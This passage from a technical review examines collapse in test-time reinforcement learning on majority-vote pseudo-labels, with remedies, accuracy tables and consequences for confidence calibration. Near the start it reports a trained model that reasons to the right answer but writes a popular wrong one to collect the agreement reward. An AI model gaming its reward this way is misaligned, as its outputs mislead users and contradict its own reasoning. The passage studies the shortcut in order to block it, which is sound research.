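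Training also penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, and the penalty adds up over tokens. Changing one token in the final answer therefore incurs a much smaller penalty than rewriting hundreds of tokens of reasoning, but earns the same reward for agreement. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the model correctly worked out that the answer was −5/3 and then wrote 1 in the answer box.

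Accuracy took longer to decline with a stronger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. It rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, then fell to 75.1% by the end of ten passes through the data.

### When right answers disappear from the samples

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems to find when the damage becomes permanent. At each training step, they measured how many pseudo-labels had changed since the last. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while pseudo-labels were still changing often, but in only 3.3% after the labels had settled. These figures must describe problems on which training went wrong, because the model's accuracy on the whole set ended at 52.1%. Pseudo-labels kept changing often for about the first third of training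 on MATH-500, and for a shorter period on the harder AIME problems.

Lin and colleagues also found that, on problems that ended up wrong or lost accuracy, the right answer had received about 58% of the votes early in training. By the reasoning in the 60–40 example, a correct majority should have grown stronger, so that example doesn't explain the decline. Some close votes may have gone the wrong way by chance, and training on other problems may have changed the answers. The decline also looks steeper than it would for a typical problem because they selected these problems by how they ended.

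They conclude that TTRL damages many more problems than it teaches the model to solve. For Llama on MATH-500, they count 53.8% of problems as damaged and 0.2% as learned, though they also give the damaged share as 60.2%. These counts are hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. Accuracy on the damaged problems fell by 63 points on average, which alone would lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, and no other large group improved. Yet overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The counts and the accuracy figures probably use different samples or starting points, so the ratio of damaged to learned problems is uncertain. For Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the problems, only 0.8% were damaged and 0.4% learned.

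### Remedies that use only the model's own samples

Wang, Wang and colleagues' remedy targets finite-sample variation. It trains with DPO on pairs of completions, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't. When the vote is close, it gives more weight to pairs that the model already orders the same way, which makes the update more cautious. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy to 45.3%, whereas TTRL cut it to 10.9%. But it also collapsed on AIME 2025 with that model, as the theory predicts for a method that can't correct a wrong majority.

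Lin and colleagues intervene while pseudo-labels are still changing. They reduce the reward for unstable pseudo-labels and give a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Later, they skip some updates on problems where the vote was once split but one answer now dominates. In the 60–40 example, the right answer would qualify for the small reward, but so would a second wrong answer with the same share, since the method can't distinguish them. Average accuracy over four sets of math problems rose from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2% with their method for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

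*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only if it has a strong majority, and also marks some answers as wrong. The strict threshold removes noisy votes, but an error the model makes consistently still passes easily.

Ye and colleagues block the shortcut that produced the "1" answers. Their method still rewards agreement, but it updates the model only on the reasoning and formatting tokens, not on the final answer. The model can then raise its reward only through reasoning that leads to a popular answer. The method also rewards each answer by its share of the votes instead of all or nothing. To estimate that share, they show the model pairs of its own solutions and ask for a short final answer. Eight solutions make 56 ordered pairs, so with the original eight answers there are 64 in total, and the model doesn't have to write any more long solutions.

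The table gives average accuracy over nine tests of mathematics, code and general skills.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Ye and colleagues' method | Reference answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

The majority-vote column overstates how well training would work without graded questions. For runs that later collapsed, Ye and colleagues used the version of the model that scored best on graded validation questions, and a developer without such questions wouldn't know when to stop training.

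Blocking the answer tokens accounts for part of the gain. Without that step, the averages fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points and the collapse returned. With partial blocking, training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, slowly got worse at a half, and collapsed quickly at three-quarters.

This remedy doesn't correct wrong pseudo-labels, so reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer still earns a reward. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B reached 14.2% with this method and 18.3% with reference answers. Sampling more completions doesn't solve the problem either. When Ye and colleagues blocked the answer tokens but left out the paired comparisons, average accuracy was 34.4% with 8 completions, 34.7% with 16 and 34.4% with 64.

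### Checking answers with tools

Correcting a wrong majority requires evidence from outside the model's own votes. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that completion counts as five votes instead of one in the main setting. In the 60–40 example, if half of the right completions and a tenth of the wrong ones pass this check, the right answer wins with 0.4 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.2 votes per completion sampled, against 0.6 × (1 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.84 for the wrong answer.

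With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method reached 20.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for TTRL. The difference is 1.5 problems out of 30, but the method also did better in all 14 other comparisons of models and tests. The gain on MATH-500 was only 1.6 points. Running the code contributed to the AIME gain, since accuracy was 18.3% when the second model judged the solutions without it.

The second model's checks were right only about 73% of the time. Giving extra votes to the solutions that passed worked better than counting only those solutions. With a very small second model, the pseudo-labels were less stable than those from an ordinary vote.

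The clearest result comes from puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A logic solver can check answers to these puzzles much more directly than a Python program can check a long mathematical solution. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with the solver's checks raised it to 78.5%. Such gains depend on having a suitable checker, and a Python interpreter can't determine whether a city is a country's capital or a biography gives the right birth date.

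A learned judge is not a substitute for such a tool. Ye and colleagues also tried three reward models that score the steps of a solution. All three runs collapsed within 40 training steps, with final accuracies between 0% and 2.2%.

### Buying labels for some questions

Wang, Lu and colleagues assume that a developer can pay for reference answers to 20% of the training questions. Choosing those questions well matters more than having the labels. (Their method is also called CARE, but it is unrelated to Rodriguez and Rohrbach's.)

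They value a true label by how much it would change the advantages. If six of a question's ten completions agree on a wrong answer and the other four are right, replacing the majority answer with the true label reverses the sign of every advantage, so this is the most valuable case. If all ten completions give the same wrong answer, every advantage is zero with either label, so getting the true one changes nothing.

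The developer can't calculate this value before buying the label, so two small classifiers estimate it from the completions. The first identifies pseudo-labels that are probably right, and the developer keeps them for training. The second ranks the other questions by the likely value of a label. The developer buys labels for the top questions, trains on them, and drops the remaining questions.

Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was as follows.

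| Model | TTRL | 20% of labels, random | 20% of labels, selected | All labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Labels for random questions hardly helped, because training still used the wrong pseudo-labels among the other 80%. The selected labels closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between TTRL and training with all labels. Part of this gain came from dropping doubtful questions. When the researchers used the true values to choose which questions to label but kept every other pseudo-label, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 35.0%, less than it did under the method with estimated values.

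Small differences between the remedies mean little, because the results for plain TTRL vary from study to study. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, TTRL reached a final accuracy of 52.1% in Lin and colleagues' tests, 57.4% in Wang, Wang and colleagues' and 61.6% in Liao and colleagues'.

### The consequence for training confidence

These experiments concern answers, but they suggest what would happen if a developer trained confidence on agreement. If the answers are frozen, as in ORCE, the completions always come from the same model, so training can't make its agreement rates worse estimates of correctness, though they may already be wrong. If the developer also rewards answers for agreement, each update can raise a wrong answer's agreement rate, which also raises the target for the model's confidence.

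The 60–40 question shows how two possible targets for confidence differ. One is the agreement rate. The other is the chance of matching the vote, which is the best confidence under RLCR's reward when the pseudo-label replaces the correctness label. The table assumes that the vote is over 65 completions and that training reaches its target.

| Training | Confidence in the wrong answer | Confidence in the right answer |
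| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers frozen, agreement rate as target | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Answers frozen, pseudo-label as target | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Answers also trained, until all completions agree | 1 | Never given |

So freezing the answers doesn't by itself keep confidence in a wrong answer moderate. A pseudo-label turns a small majority into near-certainty, and more completions make this worse. The agreement rate at least reflects that the completions disagreed.

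Rewarding answers for agreement could make confidence less useful even where it doesn't lower accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 questions, 70 had unanimous completions and 30 had split ones. Suppose training makes the split questions unanimous too, without changing which answers are right. Accuracy remains 75%, but every answer now has an agreement rate of 1, so AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Before training, a user who tolerates 15% errors could accept the 70 unanimous answers, of which 14% were wrong. After training, that user can't accept any, because agreement no longer separates those 70 answers from the rest.

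In Ye and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-7B on AMC, majority-vote training on the test problems raised the average accuracy of a completion from 22.4% to 40.7%. But the share of problems with at least one right answer among eight completions fell from 63.9% to 55.4%. The completions had become more alike, so their agreement was probably a less reliable guide to which answers to trust.

The labels worth collecting also differ. Labeling a unanimous wrong answer does not help Wang, Lu and colleagues' method, because there is no right completion to reinforce. For confidence training, that label would be among the most useful, because it would change the target from 1 to 0.

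All of this is inferred from how the answers behaved. None of these studies trained a stated confidence on agreement or compared frozen answers with changing ones. A direct test would start two runs from the same model, train confidence on agreement in both, and reward the answers for agreement in only one. Measuring AUROC and coverage on graded questions would then show whether they fall further in the run that also rewards answers.
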